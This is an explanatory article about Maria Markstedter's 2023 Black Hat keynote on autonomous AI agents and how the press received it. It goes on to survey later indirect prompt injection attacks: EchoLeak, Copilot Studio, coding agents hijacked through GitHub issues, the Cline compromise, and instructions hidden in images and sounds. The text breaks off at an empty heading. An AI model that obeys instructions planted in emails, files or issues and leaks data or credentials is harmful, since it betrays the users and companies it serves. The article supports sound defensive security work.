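# Maria Markstedter's Black Hat USA 2023 keynote, "Guardians of the AI Era"

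## What Markstedter told Black Hat in August 2023

Security researcher Maria Markstedter opened the Black Hat USA conference in Las Vegas on 9 August 2023 with a talk titled "Guardians of the AI Era: Navigating the Cybersecurity Landscape of Tomorrow". She discussed how generative AI (models that produce text, images or sound on request) would affect the work of people who defend computer systems. She argued that companies would want to go beyond chatbots to AI agents, which are systems that use such a model to pursue a goal over several steps with tools, applications and data. She thought security practice was not ready for agents with wide access to a company's data.

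Black Hat is a yearly conference where researchers present new attacks and defences to other security professionals. The summer 2023 programme had 98 briefings at the Mandalay Bay Convention Center, with Markstedter scheduled first, at nine on Wednesday morning (Black Hat, 2023). Gately (2023) reported in *Black Hat USA* that it was the largest Black Hat USA up to then, with attendees from more than 120 countries. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had been out for about nine months.

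Markstedter had made her name outside AI. She began as a penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems, and moved into reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its machine code alone. Her specialty is Arm, the processor design inside most phones. She founded Azeria Labs in 2017 to teach engineers how to attack and defend Arm devices, and she had also been chief product officer of Corellium, a startup that makes virtual versions of such devices. In an earlier interview with Microsoft, she recalled studying Arm when only phones and small connected gadgets used it, and expecting it to spread to desktops and servers, which it did. When asked for the biggest threat to organisations, she named the pace of change and security teams falling behind it, rather than a particular attack, and her keynote applied that answer to AI.

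Several trade reporters covered the talk, and their wording differs in places. The most dependable account is Crouse's *Black Hat 2023 Keynote* (2023), written for TechRepublic from a transcript of a colleague's recording. BizTech's *Black Hat USA 2023* (2023) initially misquoted Markstedter but later corrected the quotations. The full hour-long talk is on Black Hat's YouTube channel, and Class Central lists it as a free course under the title *Guardians of the AI Era*.

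### The opening session

Jeff Moss, who founded Black Hat, spoke before her. He told the audience that AI is essentially prediction, and that prediction keeps getting cheaper. A smart car predicts where to go, when to brake and when it will need fuel, using models of what people have done before. He advised IT departments to "start thinking of everything you do as a prediction issue", because the more problems they could recast that way, the sooner they would benefit from AI. He was fairly hopeful about regulation because he thought governments were, for once, moving early and the audience had a chance to help write the rules.

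He also complained that Zoom had changed its terms of service to let it train AI on what customers did in their meetings. SiliconANGLE's *Report from Black Hat* (2023) quotes him telling the audience "I'm not cool with that" and says he objected that Zoom gave him no button to refuse. In her talk, Markstedter gave the same worry, about whose data ends up in whose model, as the reason companies banned ChatGPT.

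Moss then said he would do something he had never done before, and gave the floor to Perri Adams of DARPA, the US military's research agency, who launched the two-year AI Cyber Challenge. The task, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023), was to find and fix software flaws with AI. Infosecurity Magazine put the prize money at $18.5 million, including a top prize of $4 million, and DARPA set aside another $7 million so that small businesses could afford to enter. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to lend their models and expertise. The semi-finals were planned for the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024 and the final for DEF CON in 2025.

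In the contest, AI was a tool for defenders, but Markstedter spoke mostly about AI as something else they would have to secure.

### The race for the market

Markstedter began by saying that machine learning had been in everyday products for years, including Siri, autocorrect and online shopping recommendations, but few people gave it much thought. Infosecurity Magazine quoted her as saying that large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text by predicting what comes next, were the first "to really blow our minds". OpenAI's release of ChatGPT made these tools available to everyone, whereas before, by her count, they had served one person in a hundred. Google had been cautious with its own models until then. *Security Pressures Mount Around AI's Promises & Peril*, Raywood's article for Dark Reading, reports her saying that the rise of ChatGPT ended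 Google's "peace time approach" and that everyone then jumped in.

Markstedter criticized Microsoft most harshly. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, another billion in 2021 and reportedly $13 billion in all, and it was now adding OpenAI's GPT models to its own products. "Microsoft is greatly responsible for the mess we're in right now", she said. She was almost as critical of public statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz. Altman was warning of the dangers of his technology while opening it to everyone, and Schwarz wanted regulators to wait until they saw some harm. Governments were taking different approaches. The EU and Canada were drafting laws, Britain had announced a "pro-innovation approach", and the United States was working with the companies on self-regulation.

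Her general point applied beyond Microsoft. Whenever a new type of technology arrives, companies race to dominate its market, which gives them a reason to put off security because, as Gately quoted her, "security slows it down".

She described what the companies were racing to sell as "more like a troubled teenager". She said that it lies, makes things up, "conspires and is completely unpredictable", and that people trust it anyway. Luckily, she joked, it was now in the safe hands of big technology companies competing for market share. The joke had a serious point, because a system that produces likely text has no built-in step that checks whether the text is true, and it can answer the same question differently the next time. That does limited damage as long as a person reads the answer and decides what to do with it. It matters much more once a company lets the system act on its own output,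 which she went on to discuss.

Markstedter cited the first iPhone as a precedent for this. SC Media's *Black Hat USA keynote* quotes her as saying, "It was so insecure". Everything on the phone ran as root, with the unlimited rights of a system administrator, so an attacker who found a hole in one application could take over the entire device. The phone had many critical bugs, no exploit mitigations (features that make a bug hard to turn into a working attack) and no sandboxing (which isolates applications from each other). People still bought it, and businesses still built on it. Then jailbreakers, who broke Apple's restrictions to run what they liked on their phones, kept finding new ways in, and Apple had to keep closing them. In Crouse's transcript, Markstedter says that this "sparked a wave of security" and that businesses came to see its value.

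She expected AI to go the same way. Companies would ship first and patch later, and they would patch because people like those in her audience found "creative ways to break it". She acknowledged that vendors also have their own motive, since a reputation for being easy to hack could hurt their revenue and keep them from winning users. If the iPhone is a guide, though, that motive takes hold only once the product is already widely used.

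The comparison is good evidence for her claim that customers will not wait for security, but weaker evidence for her claim that security catches up. Apple could borrow sandboxing and exploit mitigations that engineers had already worked out on larger computers. Markstedter said later in the talk that "we just don't have any solutions" for the problems that AI brings.

### From a banned chatbot to an agent on the staff

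AI first clashed with corporate security when companies banned their employees from using ChatGPT. Markstedter explained that OpenAI was a black box to these companies, and that by default anything an employee typed into the chatbot would become part of OpenAI's data set. For example, an engineer who pasted in confidential code was giving it to an outside supplier. She said that someone who looked only at these bans could conclude that businesses had rejected AI.

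Every business wanted to be an AI business, or was under pressure to look like one, and objected only to sending sensitive data outside. So a market grew for machine learning as a service, meaning cloud platforms on which a company can train or run models inside its own environment. Markstedter named Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service and Amazon's newly launched Bedrock. A company could use these to build a GPT-like model into its products, and sometimes feed it company data, without passing anything to a public chatbot.

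According to Raywood, Markstedter described AI as moving in stages. It had started as something people consulted in a browser, businesses were now integrating it into their own infrastructure, and it would "soon be native to our operating system and mobile device". The second stage changes security a good deal, because a chatbot in a browser has only what someone pastes into it, while a model inside the company's infrastructure can run right next to the customer records. The fix for the leak to OpenAI therefore also brought the model much closer to the data that the ban had tried to protect.

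Markstedter said companies really wanted autonomous agents, and even an in-house chatbot fell short of that. They wanted a "super-smart workforce that can work all hours of the day" without a salary, and preferably one that could also understand graphs, pictures and video. Models that take in more than one kind of data are called multimodal. She said the idea had been around for about two years and was starting to take off in 2023.

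She based her claim that agents were coming on experiments. AutoGPT, BabyAGI and AgentGPT each ran a language model in a loop. The user stated a goal, and the model broke it into tasks and worked through them, with the results of one task shaping the next. The startup Adept was developing ACT-1, a model meant to operate a web browser and any other software tool on a computer. Adept said it aimed to build a system that could do "anything a human can do in front of a computer".

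Markstedter acknowledged that the agents did not work well. People were "fumbling around with these agents", she said, and it was all fun and games for now, but real business uses were already growing out of them. The prototypes clearly showed what developers and their customers wanted, but gave little indication of whether anyone could make an agent reliable enough to use, or how long that would take. She based her forecast on demand, and on the iPhone's lesson that demand does not wait for a technology to be ready.

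### What an agent does to a security plan

The last part of the talk was about the consequences. Markstedter based her argument on three properties of agents: their access, their unpredictability, and their tendency to read whatever input they receive.

An agent needs the same access as an employee to do that employee's job, so companies would have to let it into many data sources and internal applications. Its actions would also be nondeterministic. An ordinary program does the same thing each time it receives the same input, while an agent that runs on a language model may take a different route to its goal each time. This makes it harder to write a threat model, which is a structured account of what a system must protect, who might attack it and how. The analyst needs a fair idea of what each component can do, but an agent with this much access can do anything its applications allow, in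 an order nobody has fixed beforehand.

Markstedter also asked how anyone could know whether to trust the output of an agent that worked partly from a company's own well-kept data and partly from the public internet. An agent working on a security problem, for instance, might download malicious code while trying to solve it. Worse, an attacker could deliberately plant instructions in what the agent reads. In this attack, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection, a model reads content such as an email or a web page and follows instructions hidden there as if the user had given them. Markstedter cited a paper from the month before, *(Ab)using Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, which showed that such instructions could be hidden in harmless-looking pictures and sounds.

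She put the danger in terms that her audience knew from phishing, the fraudulent emails that trick people into opening a file or giving up a password. The profession had spent years teaching users not to click on attachments. Now it would have to worry about an agent that opened them automatically. She asked the audience to picture a colleague who "believes anything they read on the internet" and, worse, does whatever the internet tells them. "Data infiltration", in Crouse's text, would become "rather trivial" with such agents because they have access to everything. (The reason she gave fits exfiltration, the theft of data, rather better, and that may well be what she said.)

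Hidden instructions in an email are only a nuisance if the model that reads it can do nothing but summarise it. But if the model can also search the company's files and send messages, whoever wrote the email in effect has the use of an employee's account. Nobody may notice, because the agent is meant to work without someone watching each step. One possible defence was alignment, meaning training or instructing a model to avoid actions its makers did not intend, but attackers were already writing prompts to get around it.

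Markstedter wanted the profession to rethink two things in particular. One was identity and access management, the rules and tools that decide which person or program may use which data and applications. (Crouse's text has "identity and asset management", but Gately and the SC Media article both have "access", which is the standard term.) These rules generally assume that an account belongs to either a person with a job or a program with a fixed function, and an agent is neither. Joseph Carson of the security company Delinea, who wrote about the keynote for SC Media, took from it that an agent is just another identity, and asked whether the principle of least privilege should apply to it. Under that principle, a person or program gets only the access its task requires.

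The other was data security. Markstedter said that "model data is data at the end of the day" and that a company should guard it as closely as any other sensitive data.

Markstedter raised the easy answer, keeping a human in charge of the agent, but did not think it would last. People could argue that agents should and would stay subservient, she said, but their usefulness would be "bound to the ability to be autonomous". A company that pays someone to approve each action loses much of the labour saving it hoped for, and will be tempted to stop asking for approval. If she is right, human sign-off is a stopgap, and the security has to come from somewhere else. She is surely right about the pressure on companies. It is less clear that they will drop human approval entirely, because autonomy comes in degrees. An agent that works alone on most things but asks before it moves money could still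 be well worth having.

So she told the audience they had to either show that autonomous agents with access to everything are far too risky to integrate, or accept that such agents are coming and find ways to make them safe. She said anyone who was not yet thinking about the risks of these models in their own company was "doing it wrong".

Markstedter's practical requests reflected her background in reverse engineering. Reverse engineers use tools such as Ghidra and IDA to turn a finished program's machine code back into something a person can read. She wanted equivalent tools for AI models, so that researchers could find out how a model arrives at its decisions. She also recommended that researchers follow explainable AI, the machine-learning field that studies the same question.

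Markstedter said the security industry was short of people who could do any of this. In BizTech's corrected quotation, she distinguished people who understand AI systems well enough to assess how to attack them and invent new safeguards from people who use AI to speed up their own work. Both would be in demand. She said every big technological change so far had enlarged the security industry, and there was "a lot of money" in solving the problems this one had brought. She told listeners worried about their jobs that "an AI might not replace you, but security professionals with AI skills can". McClary (2023), in *Black Hat USA day 1*, took this as a promise that jobs were safe for those willing to change with the technology.

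### Her predictions

Markstedter put dates on very little, and some of the time scales in print are the reporters' paraphrase.

1. The market for autonomous agents would take off. Infosecurity Magazine reported that she expected this over the following months, in its own words and not in a quotation.
2. Agents with access to company data and applications would become a reality inside businesses. She gave no date, and called it a possibility to take seriously.
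3. AI would turn companies' threat models upside down. Gately has this happening "in the next few years", as a paraphrase. Infosecurity Magazine has "eventually", inside quotation marks, so the vaguer version is the better attested.
4. Companies would have to rethink identity and access management, and data security with it, to accommodate agents. No date.
5. Attackers would exploit agents through content that the agents process automatically, such as email attachments, and getting at a company's data would become "rather trivial". No date.
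6. Agents would not simply stay subservient to people, because their usefulness depends on their autonomy. No date.
7. AI would follow the path of the first iPhone, with insecure products in wide use first and the patching afterwards. No date.
8. AI would be built into operating systems and phones. Raywood quotes her as saying "soon". Crouse also has her predicting that AI applications running on the phone itself would proliferate, without a date.
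9. The security industry would grow because of AI, and demand would rise for researchers who know how to handle generative models. People with AI skills, more than AI itself, would threaten the jobs of those without them. No date.

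## How the press and the audience received the talk

Trade reporters mostly liked the talk, though they emphasized different parts of it. SC Media headlined its story "In AI do not trust" and gave the most space to the coming autonomous agents. Gately's Channel Futures article led with the race among the big technology companies. Crouse's TechRepublic article focused mostly on new vulnerabilities and whether AI would take security jobs.

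Accounts of the talk also differ in tone. SC Media's headline presents it as a warning, while Crouse heard "cautious optimism" from both Markstedter and Moss. Both readings are fair. Most of what reporters quoted is about things going wrong, but SC Media also reports that Markstedter ended more calmly, telling the audience that technology had always changed and that this part of security "isn't new".

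Infosecurity Magazine (2023) called the speech "well-sourced and articulate" and named it one of five highlights of the conference. Another was the rise of attacks that use stolen identities. The security company CrowdStrike had reported that 80% of breaches now involved compromised identities, and Josh Lemos, GitLab's head of security, told the magazine that the industry had been "lacking in identity and data security". Markstedter wanted the profession to rethink both areas for AI agents. Companies were about to give these agents accounts, which were already the usual way in for attackers.

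TechTarget's *Generative AI takes center stage at Black Hat USA 2023* (2023) quotes one sentence from Markstedter's keynote, about corporations racing to dominate the market for a new technology, but gives more attention to the vendors at the conference. Tenable launched an AI product that week, and Google, IBM, Microsoft and Recorded Future had announced theirs in the spring. Some vendors already saw a plateau. Eric Skinner of Trend Micro expected a short one, because companies had quickly dealt with the obvious uses, such as helping junior analysts who were overwhelmed by alerts. Brian Fox of Sonatype attributed the plateau to the unsettled question of who owns the data that goes into a model and comes out of it. Markstedter gave a similar explanation for why companies banned ChatGPT.

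SiliconANGLE's long report from the conference quotes Moss's opening remarks but does not mention Markstedter or her main theme, autonomous agents. It covers phishing, fake online personas, disinformation and attacks on infrastructure, and reports little evidence that criminals were using ChatGPT at all. In Veracode's *Security Researchers Share Insights on Black Hat 2023 Topics and Trends* (2023), researchers who had attended did describe a quick shift towards agents, and one of them, John Simpson, gave the example of an agent that downloads, configures and runs software. They do not name Markstedter, so they may have got the idea from another session.

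### Attendees and analysts

Markstedter's joke that AI was now in the safe hands of big technology companies got a big laugh, according to Gately. The audience evidently already shared her doubts about the vendors. It is harder to tell whether they also believed what she said about agents, since few of them left written accounts.

Joseph Blankenship, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named the keynote as one of his two favourite sessions. He attended with four colleagues, and the team criticised much of the rest of the event in Forrester's *Black Hat USA 2023: Insights From Our Short Vegas Residency* (2023). They wrote that security leaders and vendors were tired of generative AI, that a well-written Python script could do most of what the AI applications on show did, and that products in actual use were hard to find. They also found many sessions "RSA-like", meaning closer to the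 RSA Conference, a larger and more commercial security event, than to what they expected of Black Hat.

The analysts nevertheless called the fatigue "irrelevant". They argued that companies would adopt the technology anyway, and that a security chief who stopped listening would have to catch up later. Markstedter had made the same argument from demand. The analysts were right that the subject would not go away. Three years later, Forrester (2026) reported that models and agents were among the main subjects of Black Hat's keynotes and briefings.

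Forrester sells research and advice. Most of the other attendees who wrote about the talk worked for companies that sell security products or services, and they usually wrote on their employers' blogs.

Joseph Carson, writing for SC Media (2023), called the keynote "amazing". He is chief security scientist at Delinea, which sells software for controlling privileged accounts, which have wide powers over a company's systems. He raised least privilege for agents and asked how a company could stop an agent from becoming overprivileged and getting out of control. He answered that the agent should have only the data it needs to make good predictions.

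Carson had a commercial reason to ask about least privilege, but it was a good question. Least privilege is fairly easy to apply to a payroll clerk, because someone can list what the job requires. Markstedter's agent chooses its own way to reach a goal, so nobody can write the whole list in advance. The agent gets stuck if the company grants too little access, but granting enough for every approach it might take means giving it the wide access that worried her. Carson did not say how much to grant, but even a rough limit would reduce the damage a hijacked agent could do, which is a decent reason to start with one.

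Michael Cocanower, who founded AdviserCyber, a security company for investment advisers, found autonomous AI "the scariest prospect" in the keynote. In his guest post *What Recent BlackHat USA Keynotes Can Tell Us About the Future*, Cocanower (2023) imagined an AI worker choosing software without instruction, and asked how its employer would know that it had not installed malware while trying to solve a problem. He added that the rules for regulated businesses such as his clients' would lag behind the technology, and that security officers would probably have to work out how to comply on their own.

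Other vendors' staff were more optimistic. Jackie McGuire, in Cribl's *Black Hat 2023 Recap* (2023), took the dangers seriously but also saw one of the largest business opportunities since the start of the internet. She thought companies that gather, filter and move data, as Cribl does, would be critical to it. Cribelar (2023), an engineer at Nucleus Security, which sells a vulnerability management product, heard the same cautious optimism as Crouse. In *Black Hat 2023 Retrospective*, he focused mainly on how defenders could put AI to good use, which was a fairly small part of what Markstedter had discussed.

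Some listeners repeated her remark about jobs in stronger terms. She had said that an AI "might not" replace security professionals, but a student attending for the first time wrote in *Top Takeaways from DEFCON!* (2023) that "you won't be replaced by AI". McClary, who also took the remark as a promise, works for Expel, which sells security monitoring, and ended her post by inviting readers to the company's booth.

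Amit Elazari, who runs the policy company OpenPolicy, had been less reassuring on a panel the day before. Greenberg (2023) reported in *Black Hat USA Panel* that she feared generative AI would remove entry-level security jobs, because junior analysts often start with the kind of writing that a language model can do. Markstedter's prediction that the industry would grow does not address this concern, because an industry can employ more people in total and still have fewer jobs for beginners.

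### Little open disagreement

Direct criticism of the talk is hard to find. The blog posts that discuss it by name praise it, summarise it or use it to introduce a product. This is weak evidence that everybody agreed, because arguments on forums and social media would be much harder to trace and bored attendees seldom write about a keynote.

There was plenty of scepticism about AI in general. As the conference began, the security podcast Down the Security Rabbithole released *DtSR Episode 563* (2023) "to throw some cold water on the madness". A Black Hat panel, whose abstract appears in Thinkst's *Forward Focus* (2023), set out to "puncture the hype". The panel complained in its abstract about the many articles claiming that people who don't use AI will lose their jobs to it, a claim close to one Markstedter made. But neither the podcast's description nor the panel's abstract mentions her.

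Another complaint fits her talk better, although Hamiel (2023) did not aim it at her. In *Black Hat AI Track Submissions*, Hamiel, who sits on the board that reviews talk proposals, described asking attendees what they wanted from the conference's AI sessions. Many were new to the subject, and the overwhelming answer was that they wanted something they could use. Markstedter had given them a problem to think about and a list of tools that somebody ought to build. A security team could do little with that right away, beyond finding out which models its company was already running. That matters less in a keynote than in a technical briefing, but anyone who came for practical help would have had reason to be disappointed.

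### How far to trust the coverage

The reports agree on her main points but are much less reliable on her exact words. Her remark about the corporate race is quoted in at least three different versions. Gately quotes her as saying that "corporate races are not driven by a concern for safety and security". SC Media quotes her as saying that "we are involved in a corporate [AI] arms race" and that the technology world follows a "credo" of moving fast and breaking things. McGuire's version refers to "corporate arms races" and uses "motto" instead of "credo". The meaning is the same each time, but at least some of these quotations must be reconstructions.

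BizTech admits in an editor's note that it published misquotations, but does not identify them. The corrected article is usable for Markstedter's quotations, but the text around them is still not fully reliable. It puts her description of the AI skills that employers would want into a passage about how to "train AI", which confuses hiring people with training a model. It also says that experts expected the AI market to reach $28.5 billion by 2028, but the source it cites gives that figure only for autonomous AI and agents.

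The summary on DZone, a site for software developers, needs the most careful reading. In *Bracing for the AI-Driven Cybersecurity Landscape of Tomorrow*, Smith (2023) attributes one warning, that an agent told to build an app might download code with a backdoor in it, to a "Sergienko" whom he never introduces. Black Hat (2023) lists no keynote speaker of that name. Crouse reports a very similar example from Markstedter, so the warning is probably hers and the name a mistake.

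Smith then gives nine recommendations for developers, including ethics testing, tracking where training data came from and isolating AI from the public internet. He does not make clear whether they are Markstedter's, but it is safer to treat them as his own. No other account of the talk has such a list, and the advice on isolation fits poorly with her argument, since she expected agents to need the internet to do their work.

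Even the better reports contain smaller errors. Crouse's article misspells Azeria Labs and has a photo caption that dates the talk a day late. It also says the attack paper Markstedter cited is about "a picture of an audio file", when the paper is about pictures and sounds. McGuire wrote that attackers could hide instructions in an image's metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside the picture. The attack in the paper hides them in the picture itself, so a defender could not remove them by stripping out the metadata. TechTarget put the later rounds of DARPA's contest at Black Hat, although the White House had announced them for DEF CON.

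Some recaps provide little evidence about the talk itself. Two from security vendors, Elastic's *What's next* (2023) and Buffo's *Key Takeaways from Black Hat 2023* (2023), describe the keynote in nearly the same words, as about the "potential benefits and risks associated with the democratization" of AI. Neither names the speaker. Greenberg also uses the phrase, for the panel the day before. The phrase may well come from publicity material. The subtitle of Smith's article repeats, almost word for word, a sentence about AI as a "double-edged sword" that Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, quotes from the conference agenda.

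Two of the main accounts also involve declared interests. Informa Tech owned both Black Hat and Channel Futures, as Gately told his readers. The security company Barracuda paid for Greenberg's trip, and Crouse worked from Greenberg's recording of the keynote. Barracuda also hosted the panel that Greenberg covered, whose speakers were mostly hopeful about generative AI. Neither connection seems to have softened the reports of Markstedter's talk, which include her sharpest remarks about the industry.

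### The same argument at Dynatrace Perform

Markstedter made her case again about six months later at Perform, Dynatrace's annual conference in Las Vegas. SiliconANGLE's *Riding the wave* (2024) dates the conference to the week of 1 February 2024, and TechRadar's *The security implications of AI integration* (2024) reports what she said there.

Much of it repeated her Black Hat argument, including the hidden instructions and the call to rethink identity and access management. She made the case for agents a little differently, saying that people still used AI by asking a question and getting an answer, and that this "just isn't the silver bullet that we were hoping for". Her description of a system with access to "a multitude of business data and apps" and permission to take nondeterministic actions closely matches SC Media's quotation from Black Hat, which is a good sign that SC Media quoted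 that passage accurately.

She also said that finding the new vulnerabilities takes an understanding of data science and of how AI systems work, as well as deep knowledge of security, threat modelling and risk management. Few people have both, so she wanted security teams and data scientists to work together much more closely. She drew on her own frustration at how little material there had been to help her when she was reverse engineering Arm processors. "You can't find vulnerabilities in a system that you don't fully understand", she said. At Black Hat she had asked for tools that would let researchers look inside a model. Now she was also asking researchers to talk to the people who build and train the models, which companies can arrange without new tools.

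Patrick Coughlin of the software company Splunk had already said on the Barracuda panel that security, IT and engineering teams would have to work together better to protect AI systems. A data scientist can explain to the security team why a model behaves unpredictably, but someone still has to decide how much access an agent should have.

She was also more positive about AI products this time. She praised composite systems, which combine several AI technologies in one product, for offering "a much more interactive and dynamic analytics experience". Her host was launching new products that week, including a tool for monitoring large language models.

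## The warning about hidden instructions, tested against later attacks

Markstedter's warning rested on a weakness in how language models take in text. A model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are word-sized pieces of text. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining prompt injection* that nothing in that sequence marks any part of it as the developer's instructions. The request "summarise this email" and the email itself are both part of the sequence, so if the email contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Developers make this less likely by training their models to put the user's wishes first, but it can still happen.

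### The paper on images and sounds

Her most technical example extended this weakness to pictures and recordings. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) attacked two open-source chatbots: LLaVA, which accepts images, and PandaGPT, which also accepts sound. Both chatbots convert a picture into lists of numbers like those they use for words, and process them together with the user's question. Changing the pixels changes these numbers and therefore the reply. The researchers used a computer to adjust a picture or recording repeatedly until the chatbot gave the reply they wanted. The adjustments preserved the content, so the chatbot could still answer questions about it.

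One doctored recording made PandaGPT reply with a phishing message. Other examples affected a whole conversation. A picture made LLaVA state an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, in its first reply. LLaVA then kept following that instruction because a chatbot processes the earlier conversation, including its own replies, again before each new answer.

The attack had major limitations. The attacker needed white-box access, meaning a full copy of the model, to work out which changes to make. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The researchers did not limit how much they changed a picture or try to hide the changes, although some looked like ordinary image-processing faults. They called their examples proofs of concept and gave no success rate. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) later pointed out that the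 user could always see the attacker's instruction in the chatbot's first reply, and presented a method that avoided this.

The paper showed that a picture can carry an instruction, but not that it can be used to steal from a company, because neither chatbot could open files or send messages. Markstedter made that inference herself, and it was reasonable. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed that an unwitting person would give the chatbot the picture, for example a photo from a job application, but an agent that opens attachments by itself wouldn't need anyone to do this.

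The attack puts instructions in a picture or recording that is itself the model's input. Crouse describes it as putting them "into code an AI might then access", but it involves no such code.

### The other talk at the same conference

Like Markstedter, Greshake, Endres and colleagues raised the problem at Black Hat in 2023. Their briefing, *Compromising LLMs*, was entirely about indirect prompt injection, which they had described that February in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", recommended the talk to his readers and, in a blog post also titled *Compromising LLMs*, called it "the big Black Hat 2023 Prompt Injection talk".

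They had better evidence than she did, because they had attacked a product that people were using. Text on a web page could make Microsoft's Bing Chat coax a user into giving their name and then pass it to the attacker through a link. A variant worked without a click. They also expected instructions that would stay in an assistant's memory or spread from one model to another, and one of their slides read "Why just text?"

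Their conclusion was bleaker than hers. They discussed partial measures, including retraining, sandboxing and using a second model as a supervisor, and then said, "There is no mitigation, and there can be no mitigation."

### The email that nobody clicked

Markstedter had described an agent that processes a malicious email attachment automatically. The first well-documented case close to this came in 2025, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail and files. Copilot searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let a single email make Copilot leak whatever else was in that input. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished its patch in May, and they published in June. *EchoLeak*,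 by Reddy and Gujral, describes the several safeguards the attack had to get past, including a classifier Microsoft had built to catch injected instructions. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft said that no attacker had reached sensitive user data.

EchoLeak confirms most of her scenario. The victim did not have to click on anything, and the email was dangerous because software read it automatically. The attack was simpler than the one she described, since it needed no attachment or autonomous agent, only an assistant that looked things up for its user.

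Zenity, a startup that sells security for AI agents, came closer still to Markstedter's warning at Black Hat in August 2025. Its researcher Tamir Ishay Sharbat used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build a customer-service agent modelled on one that the consultancy McKinsey used. He sent it emails containing instructions, and it emailed back customer records without human intervention. Wagenseil (2025) reports in *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* that Sharbat told the audience such agents often filter inputs and outputs, "but there's no filter between the LLM and its tools". Zenity had found more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that dealt with the internet, though not all necessarily had customer data.

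A year later, researchers at the security company Novee attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Underhill (2026) in *Black Hat 2026*. They targeted the agents in the companies' own repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share code, with the default settings on. The agents processed issues, the bug reports and requests that outsiders can file, so the researchers used an issue where the earlier attack had used a malicious email. The table gives the outcomes reported by Underhill, Wagenseil, Infosecurity Magazine and SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*.

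| Product | How the instructions arrived | What the researchers achieved | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Email | Theft of data from Copilot's input | Microsoft patched it |
| ChatGPT linked to Google Drive | Shared file | Theft of access keys stored in the Drive | OpenAI patched it |
| Copilot Studio | Emails to a customer-service agent | Theft of a customer database | Microsoft patched it and paid a bounty |
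| Cursor, a coding tool, linked to Jira | Support ticket | Theft of credentials | Cursor called it a known issue and advised changing the settings |
| Salesforce Einstein | Customer-service case | Rerouting of customers' messages | Salesforce fixed it in July 2025 |
| Google Gemini | Attacker's planted prompt | A false answer with the attacker's bank account in it | Google added several layers of defence |
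| Anthropic's Claude Code | GitHub issue | Control of the machine that ran the agent, and theft of credentials | Anthropic issued several patches |
| Google's Gemini CLI | GitHub issue | Theft of credentials, with a possible route into released software | Google rated it 10 out of 10 for severity and changed its trust rules for unattended use |
| OpenAI's Codex | Instruction file that the agent could overwrite | Instructions that persisted across stages of a job | OpenAI separated the stages and documented the file as untrusted |

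Zenity had listed the Gemini, Cursor and Einstein flaws as ones the vendors would not fix, but Google and Salesforce told SecurityWeek that they had fixed theirs. At Black Hat 2026, Zenity hijacked AI agents in five browsers, including Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas, again without a click from the user, the Israeli news site CTech reported. The month before, four other research teams had compromised agents within a ten-day period, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traced all four attacks to the same flaw.

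### Attacks outside the laboratory

All of those attackers were researchers. Markstedter had predicted that criminals would do the same, but for two years there was little sign of it. Google told SecurityWeek in 2025 that the technique was rare outside research. In April 2026 Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for hidden instructions. According to SecurityWeek, the search found pranks, search-engine tricks, attempts to keep AI agents away and some malicious text. A few of the instructions were meant to make an AI send out passwords or keys, but Google concluded that attackers "have yet not productionized this research at scale", as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026), a study from the same month, also found such text on live websites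 and described it as a growing source of tension between sites and the AI systems that read them.

By then at least one attack had probably worked. In December 2025 the makers of Cline, an AI coding tool, set an agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. They allowed it to run commands and let any GitHub user trigger it. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could take over the agent through an issue's title. On 17 February 2026 someone with a stolen publishing token released an altered version of Cline, which installed a second program on users' machines and remained available for about eight hours. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* links the theft to the flaw Khan had found. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested the flaw only on a copy of Cline's repository. Cline said the release contained no malicious code, but whoever held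 the token could have sent users something much more harmful.

Criminal interest has since grown. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). A month later Underhill (2026) wrote in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were building tools for such attacks. Markstedter seems to have predicted the right kind of attack, but it took about three years to appear, and this evidence doesn't show that data theft through agents has become "rather trivial" for ordinary criminals.

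The attacks in these accounts used text rather than the doctored pictures and sounds she stressed, because text takes almost no effort to produce and works on models whose internals the attacker has never seen. The 2023 method needed a copy of the model. Even attacks through images have mostly relied on words. NVIDIA's researchers write that attackers have traditionally put readable text into a picture, for example on a sign or a T-shirt, for the model to read.

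Still, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Google's search covered the text of web pages and would have missed an instruction in the pixels of a photo. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), which uses images to extract data from systems that search a private store of documents, notes that the filters in practical use also check only the text, not the accompanying picture. NVIDIA adds that newer models process images and sound without first turning them into text, which allows attacks that don't depend on written words. I would not dismiss the image attack, but a company with limited time should worry about attacks through email first.

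### Has AI had its iPhone moment?

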